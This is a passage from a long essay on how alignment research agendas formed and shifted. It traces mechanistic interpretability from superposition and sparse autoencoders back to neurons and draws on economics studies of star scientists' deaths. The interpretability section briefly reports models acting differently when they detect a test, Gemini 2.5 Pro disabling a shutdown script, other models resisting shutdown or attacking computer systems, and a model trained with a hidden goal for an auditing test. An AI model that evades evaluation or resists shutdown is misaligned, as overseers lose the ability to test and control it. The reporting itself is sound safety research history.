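Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano controlled how quickly neural networks improved. Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the publication Transformer notes that a university could then have afforded to train an early language model. Ngo himself rejects the claim that only OpenAI could have produced such models, because computing was getting cheaper. One commenter estimated that people concerned with alignment brought the advances forward by two to four years at most, but didn't show how he arrived at the figure. On this explanation, researchers would have turned to machine learning whoever led the field, because it was producing results.

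The availability of language models probably explains much of the general direction in which researchers moved. By the early 2020s, someone with an idea about alignment could test it on a language model, which Benson-Tilsen couldn't have done in 2016. This explains the timing less well. DeepMind's researchers could read about OpenAI's early language models, but its senior scientists had other ideas about how to reach AGI and paid the models little attention. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, says that Irving's arrival from OpenAI was the deciding factor. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and later led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. But OpenAI also released GPT-3 in 2020, so DeepMind might soon have changed course without him.

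MIRI's response is harder to explain by deep learning alone. Both groups saw the same rapid progress with neural networks. Christiano's circle studied the new systems, while MIRI, whose founder had long thought alignment much harder than they did, campaigned to stop people building them. The groups' earlier beliefs about the difficulty of alignment therefore probably affected how they responded. The public record doesn't show how many people in either group had reached those beliefs for themselves.

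## How interpretability research grew and changed course

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have documented their decisions better than those in decision theory or RLHF. They tested their favourite tool, published disappointing results and explained in public why they were changing direction. If people changed direction because of those results while prominent researchers still recommended the old one, deference can't be the main explanation for the change.

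### Neurons, circuits and superposition

A neuron in an artificial network takes in many numbers and puts out one. To learn what a neuron in an image model responds to, researchers show the model thousands of pictures and look at the ones that produce the neuron's highest outputs. If those pictures all show wheels, the neuron is probably a wheel detector. A neuron in a later layer might combine the outputs of window and wheel detectors, responding only when windows appear above wheels, and so detect cars. Researchers call a connected group of neurons like this a circuit.

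In an April 2025 essay, Amodei credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand networks piece by piece. He admits that his history is coloured by what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2020 Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues published *Zoom In*, an introduction to circuits that drew on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network.

Some of the network's neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and Cammarata had also found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a set of dog detectors. They explained this by *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

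Two neurons could store three concepts this way. If the two neurons' outputs are the axes of a graph, "cat", "car" and "piano" can be arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. A later part of the network checks for a concept by measuring how far the current activity points along its arrow. When only "cat" is active, the readings are 1 for cat and −½ for each of the others, and the network can ignore negative readings. When "cat" and "car" are both active, each has a reading of ½, which is weaker but still correct. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and all three readings are 0.

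So superposition works if few concepts are active at once, but a person looking at either neuron would see a jumble of cats, cars and pianos.

### Sparse autoencoders

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. Its researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to pull the concepts apart. The autoencoder turns the first network's activity, $x$, into a long list of features, $f_i$, and then uses the features to build an approximate copy of the activity, $\hat{x}$. A typical one learns by making this quantity as small as possible:

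$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises strong activity spread over many features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the example above, researchers would hope to get three features from the two neurons, one for each concept.

They had good reasons to want an alternative to neurons. In the small language model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls this result alongside one from a project he had started at OpenAI, also in 2023. In that project, only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure used.

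### Why people joined

Interpretability research grew quickly, though Olah and colleagues still called the field small in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025) had co-authors at more than a dozen institutions, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University. In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin said that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years. Nanda put the number at a couple of hundred.

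Hendrycks made his charge about Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article he wrote with Laura Hiscott (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). The article describes several methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model's decision, but for some of these maps, the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different set of texts and found another pattern. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a large model involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

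Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued that compressing terabytes of model weights into an explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out the rare cases where danger often lies. They wanted researchers to study patterns across many neurons instead, an approach Hendrycks has used in his own work.

This record is a good reason to doubt the methods, but it doesn't show why people joined the field. Hendrycks and Hiscott name no grantmaker who copied Anthropic and no researcher who chose the field for its funding. The best support for their charge is the timing of two public statements. Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, and in April Amodei called for more interpretability research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

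Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more ordinary explanation in 2024, which Transformer quotes: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They were describing academics in natural language processing, some of whom took up mechanistic interpretability because so many students wanted supervisors for it. In those departments, the students were influencing the professors. Other academics complained that the students ignored mainstream conferences and rediscovered existing methods. If so, the students had probably learned about the subject elsewhere, perhaps from the companies and from training programmes like MATS.

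Defenders can reply that the research has made discoveries. Nanda's team describes a project in which researchers found features that seemed to mark whether a language model knew anything about a named person or thing. By turning these features up or down, the researchers could make the model invent facts about something unfamiliar or claim ignorance about something it knew. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This test was somewhat easy because the colleagues also had the training data, and a clever search of it could reveal the goal.

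Outside researchers have also checked some results. Neuronpedia published replications and extensions of Anthropic-style circuit tracing by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. But most of these successes came after the field began growing quickly, so they can't explain the early growth. The first recruits were betting on a promising idea, and Olah's reputation was probably part of what made it look promising to many of them.

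### DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It first tried to improve the trade-off in the formula above by getting a more accurate copy from the same number of active features. It succeeded, but couldn't say what a smaller error meant, because nobody expected a perfect copy and nobody knew how accurate an imperfect one had to be. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says its first six months taught it little about whether sparse autoencoders would do what people hoped.

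The team learned much more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The standard tool for this is a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number in the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder lets a probe use a few recognisable features instead of thousands of raw numbers. The team expected this version to work better on messages unlike its training examples, because a feature that meant "asking for a weapon" should mean the same thing in any style of writing.

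The prediction was mostly wrong. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at spotting harmful intent. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. Another group found that they were better at detecting personal information, but did worse when all the text was in English.

The DeepMind team concluded that sparse autoencoders were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but that researchers who already knew what they were looking for did better to collect examples and train a probe. The team thought sparse autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

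The newsletter edition of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article incorrectly said that DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability. The website version correctly said sparse autoencoders. Newsletter readers could have concluded that a leading group had given up on mechanistic interpretability.

That same month, Anthropic (2025) published research that still followed the older plan of finding interpretable features and then tracing the circuits connecting them. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, its researchers acknowledged that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, and they called interpretability one of Anthropic's "highest-risk, highest-reward investments". So in spring 2025, a newcomer who wanted to defer to the field's leaders would have had to choose which of them to follow.

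### Nanda's team changes course

In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. He no longer expected it to fully explain how a model works, but thought it had a good chance of being moderately useful. In December, he and seven colleagues announced that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and urged other researchers to join them in what they called pragmatic interpretability.

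Their main example came from Anthropic. In its usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, partly because the model could tell it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on a pair of prompts, one that suggested a test and one that didn't. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity during the tests, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, although many researchers had hoped they would find cleaner versions of such concepts.

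Nanda's team now wants researchers to start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they told the model that shutting down came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside it. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.

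The call to join was an attempt by well-known people to change what others worked on, but it was easier than most such attempts to judge on its merits. The team listed the beliefs its argument depended on, such as that research should produce useful results within about ten years. It also said that its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven science the field needed, and that it couldn't tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

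### The objections

Richard Ngo objected in the comments that people rarely make important discoveries by asking what impact they will have. He imagined Newton or Darwin trying to plan the effects of theories they didn't have yet, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Ngo worried more that a generation of safety researchers had given up on fundamental progress before they understood what they were giving up. He later clarified that much of his criticism was about other work, and that he considered Nanda's approach more principled than most of it.

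Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team thanks for being right about many of these points before they were, replied that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements. By the end, each had conceded that he had exaggerated the other's position. They still disagreed about whether a large body of engineering-style safety work reduces risk overall, which no test of sparse autoencoders could settle.

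The team's method may also favour some kinds of results over others. Suppose one researcher spends a month tracing how a model decides to lie, and another spends an afternoon writing a better prompt. If the prompt catches slightly more lies, a team that judges work only by task performance will drop the tracing project. That is reasonable if the team only wants to catch lies today, but it may lose knowledge it will need when the prompt stops working. The team replies that a task can also test understanding, for example if researchers have to predict what a change to the prompt will do.

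Lindsey, by contrast, told Nanda's team that he finds such tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help along the way. His five-person team often starts with a vague question and tries things until they find something interesting. Nanda's team thinks this works because Lindsey has excellent judgement and early access to new models. A student who copied his approach without either might find nothing after a year of work.

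One commenter thanked Nanda for the announcement because "most people pivot quietly". The commenter listed Hendrycks and Hiscott's article as a recent statement of the same criticism, and blamed the approach's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. But the commenter gave no evidence about why any researcher had chosen the approach. Worship of Olah also does not easily explain why Nanda's team publicly made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after working on them for about a year, while Olah's company carried on with them.

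### Did other groups follow?

Anthropic's interpretability team eventually made a similar change. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted over the past year from trying to fully understand networks towards research likely to help safety within about eighteen months. Claude Mythos 5.2 had become much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning might catch fewer faults. The team also had real incidents to investigate, including models attacking people's computer systems.

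Someone at Anthropic could have reached this decision from those facts without reading the DeepMind post. The influence may have run the other way, since Nanda's team used Lindsey's work as its leading example, thanked him for influencing their thinking, and got his comments on a draft. The two groups probably influenced each other while looking at the same misbehaving models.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, also moved away from sparse autoencoders. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), two of the company's leaders described a shift towards studying the geometry of a model's internal activity. The geometry work was a new way to pursue understanding, though they also used probes to train a model to make up fewer facts. In the comments on the DeepMind post, another researcher linked to an essay from almost a year earlier that explained why they were leaving mechanistic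 interpretability for something more practical.

Others disagreed openly. David Bau, an academic who had commented on the draft, replied with *In Defense of Curiosity*. Four days after the DeepMind post, another researcher published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* on the same forum, where it got about as many votes. Interpretability was still popular with MATS applicants in summer 2026, although some interpretability streams may have adopted the pragmatic approach.

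Test results and the behaviour of new models explain the larger groups' change of course better than Nanda's authority does. Much less is known about why trainees switched projects, because they rarely publish their reasons.

### The return to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. A main attraction of the autoencoders had been that they could describe this activity with few units. Neurons can do this without a second network.

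In October, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, went further and argued that he and Olah had misread their own evidence. He now thinks the car circuit was ordinary generalisation. If the network had been storing the car among dog detectors, some later part should have read the combination back out, but he found none that did. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

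When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with more modern design features but the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. In a smaller version, one neuron might cover every kind of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition explained why the original neurons were hard to interpret, the smaller network should have mixed cars with unrelated things.

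Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Many neurons that seemed to mix several ideas had grown from a single one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing", and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from Goodfire that Cammarata co-authored, followed in November.

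The first substantial support from elsewhere came from Anthropic later that month. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts because it fires in a question about password cracking and in another about the Gospels, but in both cases it contributes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

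Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. He could be right even if Cammarata's 90% is accurate, because knowing what each part of a model does is far from knowing how the parts work together. Goodfire also sells interpretability, so optimism about the subject is good for its business.

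Tigges and colleagues had found that they could switch off all but the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model and raise its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to label, a person may have to consider many more of them at once in a larger model.

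Results with neurons are also consistent with the lesson of the DeepMind tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Sparse autoencoders have much the same strengths and weaknesses, but cost more to make.

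### Had the field abandoned neurons too early?

Given the evidence available in 2023, most researchers had good reason to try something other than studying neurons. Two separate projects had scored neurons in language models and found hardly any they could interpret. Much of the later success with neurons also depended on newer models and on AI agents that could run many experiments, so a larger effort in 2023 might well have failed.

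The general theory had weaker support than its popularity suggested. The car circuit was the only example of its kind that Olah and Cammarata published, and Cammarata says it was the only one he ever saw. To his knowledge, nobody has since published a second example with the right structure. InceptionV1 was small and easy to get, so checking the example would have taken little effort. Two researchers working on it for six months would have used about half a percent of a year's effort in a field of a couple of hundred researchers.

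*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, published in 2022, also gave a reason to check. It showed that a network's design affects how readable its neurons are. One change raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, though it may also have hidden other concepts, as someone who believed in superposition would have feared. Even before the change, the share was far above the 1.7% that OpenAI's project found a year later, so conclusions about neurons evidently depended a good deal on the model and the measure.

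The evidence therefore justified moving most people to sparse autoencoders, but not leaving so few on neurons. Shone and Dunlap note that few of today's tools use neurons. Deference to Olah may explain part of this, as may the appeal of a new method with a number to improve. But Cammarata had been as convinced as anyone, so followers who had asked him for his reasons would have got a sincere but mistaken answer. Nobody published a serious re-examination of the car circuit for about six years, until Cammarata did so himself. Outside researchers first tested his new claims within six weeks.

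## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

Economists can study how a leading scientist affects a field by comparing biomedical topics that lost their leader with similar topics that kept theirs. Biomedical research is large and well documented enough to allow many such comparisons, whereas nobody can rerun the past ten years of interpretability research with a less famous founder to see whether someone would have re-examined the car circuit sooner. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 leading scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less on the topic and everyone else published more.

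### Why deaths are useful evidence

Leaders usually have reasons for leaving a topic. If Varga gave up studying deception because the work wasn't making progress, and newcomers then stopped arriving, the topic's poor prospects could explain both. But a leader's fatal heart attack has nothing to do with how promising the topic is. Economists call such deaths a natural experiment, because something close to chance determines which topics lose their leaders.

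Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 "stars", about 5% of academic life scientists in the United States. Each had exceptional funding, citations or patents, belonged to a national academy, or had won major awards early in their career. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants, at a median age of 61. About half died after a long illness and 41% died suddenly.

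The economists then identified the papers on each star's topic with a tool in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, that finds related papers by their titles, abstracts and subject keywords. They didn't use citations or shared authorship because the definition of a topic would then have depended partly on whom the star knew. For each paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the position biologists give to the head of the laboratory, they treated the related papers as a small subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003, had 12 of these last-author papers. One, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related papers. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total.

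For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues found 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive. They built each one around a paper from the same journal and year as a deceased star's paper, with a similar number of authors and citations and a last author of similar age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by a biophysicist who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz.

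The matched subfields show what would probably have happened without the death. Suppose a subfield produced 10 papers a year before its star died and 9 a year afterwards, while similar subfields with living stars fell from 10 to 8. The death apparently raised output by 12.5%, because 9 is 12.5% more than the expected 8. In the real data, output in both groups was already falling when the star died, and it then fell more slowly in the subfields that had lost a star.

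The statistical model makes this comparison for all the subfields at once:

$$E[y_{it}]=\exp\left(\beta_0+\beta_1 D_{it}+\beta_2 D_{it}T_i+f(\text{age}_{it})+\delta_t+\gamma_i\right)$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of papers in subfield $i$ in year $t$. $D_{it}$ is 1 in the years after the death, or after the same date in a matched subfield, and $T_i$ is 1 only for subfields that lost their star. The last three terms control for the subfield's age, the calendar year and lasting differences between subfields. $\beta_2$ measures the effect of the death and corresponds to a change of $100(e^{\beta_2}-1)$ per cent in the number of papers.

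### Who published less and who published more

Azoulay and colleagues treated anyone who had ever written a paper with the star as a collaborator. They also counted grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

| Change after the star's death | Papers | NIH grants |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Non-collaborators | +8.6% | +11.6% |
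| Everyone | +5.2% | +4.7% |

The estimates of both overall increases are too imprecise to rule out no change. For papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 11%.

A 21% fall in collaborators' papers and a 9% rise in everyone else's add up to an increase because collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers. In a subfield that would otherwise have had 100 papers, collaborators' papers fall from 11 to 8.7 and everyone else's rise from 89 to 96.7, for a total of about 105. The article describes the newcomers' extra output as "largely offset" by the collaborators' decline, but in this example the decline offsets less than a third of it. The study also leaves out the star's own papers, and the loss of those the star would have gone on to write would offset some more.

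Both effects grew over time, and neither appeared in the years before the death. Non-collaborators also published more when the analysis included only sudden deaths, so the result doesn't depend on stars who had time to choose their successors. The economists could identify authors only if they worked at US medical schools or held NIH grants. A former collaborator at a drug company or a foreign university would therefore count as a non-collaborator, though this should affect both groups of subfields equally.

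### What the newcomers worked on

The additional papers were often highly cited. Non-collaborators wrote no more papers than expected in the least-cited quarter of the biomedical literature, but they wrote 13% more between the 75th and 95th citation percentiles, 26% more between the 95th and 99th, and about 38% more in the top 1%. Papers in the top 1% are rare, and more than a third of the subfields had none by non-collaborators in the whole period, so the 38% increase amounts to few papers in any one subfield.

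Most of the additional authors had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. They were usually established scientists who had worked on other topics, rather than beginners. This surprised Azoulay and colleagues, because the star's existing competitors seemed better placed to take over.

The newcomers mostly worked on questions close to the star's own, but cited newer research and more work from outside the subfield. The number of papers that didn't cite the star at all rose by 16%, twice the increase for papers that did. The equivalent in Varga's field would be an expert on insurance fraud who arrives after his death and also tries to detect deception in AI models, but with methods Varga's group had never used. These findings are some of the best evidence that a leader's presence can keep alternatives out. But as far as Azoulay and colleagues could tell, the newcomers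 mostly added to the star's findings and didn't overturn them.

### Deterrence or control?

A star could keep outsiders away by blocking their grants and papers. Azoulay and colleagues found that only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. An earlier study by two of the same economists found panel membership among 4.5% of a smaller group of stars (about five of 112), so the two studies must have defined or counted membership differently. Even 4.5% is far too low for panel seats to explain the result.

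The economists conclude that outsiders stay away because they don't want to challenge a famous scientist. If so, Ruth might drop her rival method without Varga ever criticizing it. But they infer this mainly by ruling out direct control, and they have no record of anyone deciding to stay away. Their counts also omit anonymous peer reviews, which a star could use to block many papers without holding any office.

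To look for further clues, they split the subfields in half in several ways and measured the rise in non-collaborators' papers in each half. The last six rows of the table cover only the subfields of the more heavily cited stars.

| Subfields divided by | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |
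| How closely related the papers are | +22% | +7% |
| How much the papers cite each other | +17% | +10% |
| How tightly knit the coauthors are | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials written by collaborators | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

The first three rows fit deterrence, since more newcomers arrived after the death of a more eminent star. But funding has the widest gap of the three. A well-funded star's death may also free grant money for outsiders to win, which would fit the view that resources steer researchers. The study can't separate the two explanations, because the most intimidating scientists also tend to have the largest grants.

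The remaining rows suggest that surviving collaborators can keep outsiders away. There were fewer newcomers where collaborators had written more editorials, which the economists used as a rough sign of who was a journal editor, and where collaborators sat on grant panels or held more of the funding. Stars did not get powerful collaborators at random, so these are only correlations, and many are imprecise. For example, the −8% for grant panels comes from less than a tenth of the subfields in that comparison, and its confidence interval runs from about −23% to +11%.

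Later writers have sometimes described these results less carefully. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021), an essay on how outsiders contribute to science, reports that the influx of outsiders "did not occur" where the star's associates kept their influence over journals or funding. In the 2019 estimates, however, non-collaborators' papers still rose by about 9% where collaborators had written the most editorials, although that figure is only borderline statistically significant.

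In alignment, how a funder could encourage more rivals to Varga's approach depends on which explanation is right. If a biased grant panel is keeping them out, the funder could replace it fairly easily. If outsiders are intimidated, the funder would have to persuade them that they have a chance, perhaps by reserving money for competing methods or by getting Varga to say publicly which parts of his problem he can't solve.

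### What collaborators lose

The same deaths are also evidence that people benefit from working with a leader. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin, 2010) followed the coauthors of 112 star scientists who died suddenly. The coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% and stayed down. The measure of output covers everything a coauthor published, whatever the topic, and gives more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

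In a working-paper version, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) tested several explanations for the decline. If the cause was that coauthors had lost a partner in current projects, close and recent collaborators should have suffered much more than people who had written one paper with the star years before, but the differences were small and could have been due to chance. If the cause was that they had lost a patron, former students and coauthors whose star had been on a grant panel should have suffered more, but there was no sign that either group did.

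Coauthors whose research closely resembled the star's suffered larger losses. So did those whose star had been heavily cited, though this is less certain. People who had only appeared with the star in the middle of long author lists seemed to lose nothing. The economists conclude that coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they couldn't rule out every form of patronage, such as a star's influence with journal editors. They studied people who already had faculty jobs, so the decline doesn't measure what a student loses when a supervisor dies.

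This suggests that Ruth could gain more than money and contacts from working with Varga. But the two studies together suggest that collaborators work on a star's topic partly because the star is there. After the star died, their output on the topic fell by about 21%, while their output on all topics fell by 5 to 8%. The studies used different samples and measures, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the larger fall probably came from collaborators moving to other work. A scientist's death doesn't make a question less important, so some collaborators may have chosen the question to work with the star or share a laboratory, or found they couldn't make progress on it alone.

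Working near a star may also make researchers less original. *Don't follow the leader* (2023) reports that, as a group, the academics closest to a living superstar showed the lowest potential for innovation, although their papers attracted more citations. This is a correlation, and it could arise because stars attract people who prefer to develop existing ideas. Collaborators can also become more productive while their work becomes more alike.

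### Do old scientists resist new ideas?

The title of the 2019 study comes from a popular paraphrase of a remark by Max Planck, a founder of quantum physics. Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. Historians and sociologists have tested this claim against several scientific revolutions and found little support for it.

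David Hull and two colleagues studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution. Those who still rejected it ten years after he published it were almost a decade older on average. But among the great majority who had accepted it by then, age made no difference to how quickly they did so.

Peter Messeri found the opposite of Planck's pattern among 96 North American earth scientists. In the early 1960s, most geologists still thought the idea of moving continents was absurd. The few who had adopted it by 1963 had been in the profession an average of 19 years longer than those who hadn't. Younger scientists caught up only after 1966, when strong new evidence had made the idea respectable. Messeri argued that supporting an unorthodox idea can damage a career, and that senior scientists are better able to take that risk. In alignment, too, the people who publicly abandoned a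 popular method have sometimes been prominent researchers.

These studies cover theories that eventually won. If old scientists had managed to bury a good theory permanently, nobody would have included it.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that leaders have more influence over ordinary research, where no decisive discovery forces everyone to change their minds. Most of the rise in outsiders' papers came from subfields whose stars had died relatively young, while the effect for older stars was small and imprecise, so old age alone doesn't explain the results. The rise was also largest where the star's own work had been losing momentum. In an earlier version of the study, a 2015 working paper revised in 2018, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin concluded that stars tend to keep their positions "a bit too long", but that phrase does not appear in the published article.

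In a much larger study, published in *Science* in May 2026, Lingfei Wu and colleagues analysed the careers of 12.5 million scientists, according to the University of Pittsburgh's news site (Pittwire, 2026). For each year a scientist aged, the papers they cited were on average about one month older. The team also found signs that senior researchers push younger colleagues to cite older work, both within research groups and through peer review. As scientists aged, their papers became less "disruptive", meaning that later papers citing them were more likely to cite their references too.

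Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index only describes how people cite. If only three later papers cite a paper or its sources, and two cite the paper but not its sources while one cites both, the paper scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, which is well above zero. When they looked up the results by country, the most disruptive were Iraq, where 57.5% of papers had a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56%. China's share was 27%, although its scientists had been publishing for about as long on average as those in Iraq and Nigeria. They suspect that the index partly reflects features of small or poorly funded research systems, such as a habit of citing local work.

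Their objection is persuasive. It also weakens part of the 2019 study, which relied on a similar index for its claim that the newcomers hadn't radically disrupted their subfields. The finding that ageing scientists cite older papers doesn't depend on the index, but it doesn't show that they block new ideas.

### Openings without a death

Few later studies independently test what happens after a star dies. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), for example, includes subfields that had lost a star, but it controls for the deaths while studying a different question.

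Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, study a similar opening in machine learning, the parent field of much alignment research. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet did far better than earlier methods at recognising images, and deep learning soon displaced much of what leading researchers knew how to do. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 people who had published at either of two top conferences in the decade before AlexNet. They scored each person's new papers from 0 to 100 for similarity to that person's earlier ones.

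After the change, researchers who stuck to their old subjects published more but attracted fewer citations. Scoring ten points higher on this tendency was associated with about 0.3 more papers a year at these conferences and a citation rank about two percentile points lower. Previously successful researchers and members of established teams adapted more slowly. Bao and colleagues think this gave lower-status researchers an opening like the one that follows a star's death, even though nobody had left.

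The difference in citations is modest, and researchers chose for themselves whether to adapt, so other differences between them could explain some of it. Not all leaders of the change were outsiders. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were already prominent when they helped found a new deep learning conference in 2013. Still, the study makes it plausible that newcomers to alignment needn't wait for anyone to leave, since a new kind of model can make famous researchers' expertise less useful while they are still running large groups.

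### How far the results apply to alignment

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to other kinds of research. They studied a large, mature profession, and more than 200,000 people worked at US medical schools in 2015. When a star died, many trained scientists in neighbouring subfields could move in and apply to the same public funder as before. Alignment is a far smaller field. Outsiders entering it would probably come from machine learning, and they might have to find a new funder as well as a new topic.

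The newcomers in the study didn't publish more papers or win more grants in total. They moved effort out of other topics, and the study couldn't show whether science lost more in those topics than it gained in the new one. If Varga's death brought ten people into deception research from work on making chatbots faster, alignment would gain ten researchers. If they all came from research on how models acquire goals, alignment would gain nobody, and it could be worse off if that topic already had few researchers.

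Azoulay and colleagues call the effect on society ambiguous and make no policy recommendations, because the stars had probably done much more good than harm over their careers, and the outsiders who replaced them were unusually likely to become stars themselves. A leader who keeps rivals away may therefore once have been an outsider with new ideas.

The economists also suggest that gatekeeping may help a new field. Researchers who share assumptions and methods can build on each other's work, and some people may take a risk on an unproven subject because they hope to lead it one day. Interpretability may have benefited when a small group agreed on what a circuit was and which network to study. But agreement in a new field can also protect a mistake, as may have happened with the car circuit. The economists didn't test their suggestion, so it can't justify keeping rivals out of alignment. But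 because gatekeeping may affect new fields differently, a result from mature fields can't show that it harms a young one.

Access to equipment may matter more. Azoulay and colleagues expect that where research needs expensive, specialised machines, the rules for using them will favour insiders when a leader dies. They came closest to testing this by comparing subfields with many clinical trials, which need large organisations to run them, with all other subfields. The effects of a leader's death were similar in size, but there were too few trial-heavy subfields for a precise estimate, and clinical trials are not much like research that depends on a machine such as a particle accelerator.

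Frontier AI models may be more like the accelerator. If Varga led a team inside an AI company and died, the company would probably replace him with somebody who already had access to its unreleased models. An outsider with a better idea might have no way to test it on those models. Outsiders could enter more easily if the topic could be studied with open models, as much interpretability research can be. So a leader's departure is likely to open some parts of alignment to outsiders much more than others. Azoulay and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold for industrial research, where market signals influence what people work on.

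### When a leader changes course instead

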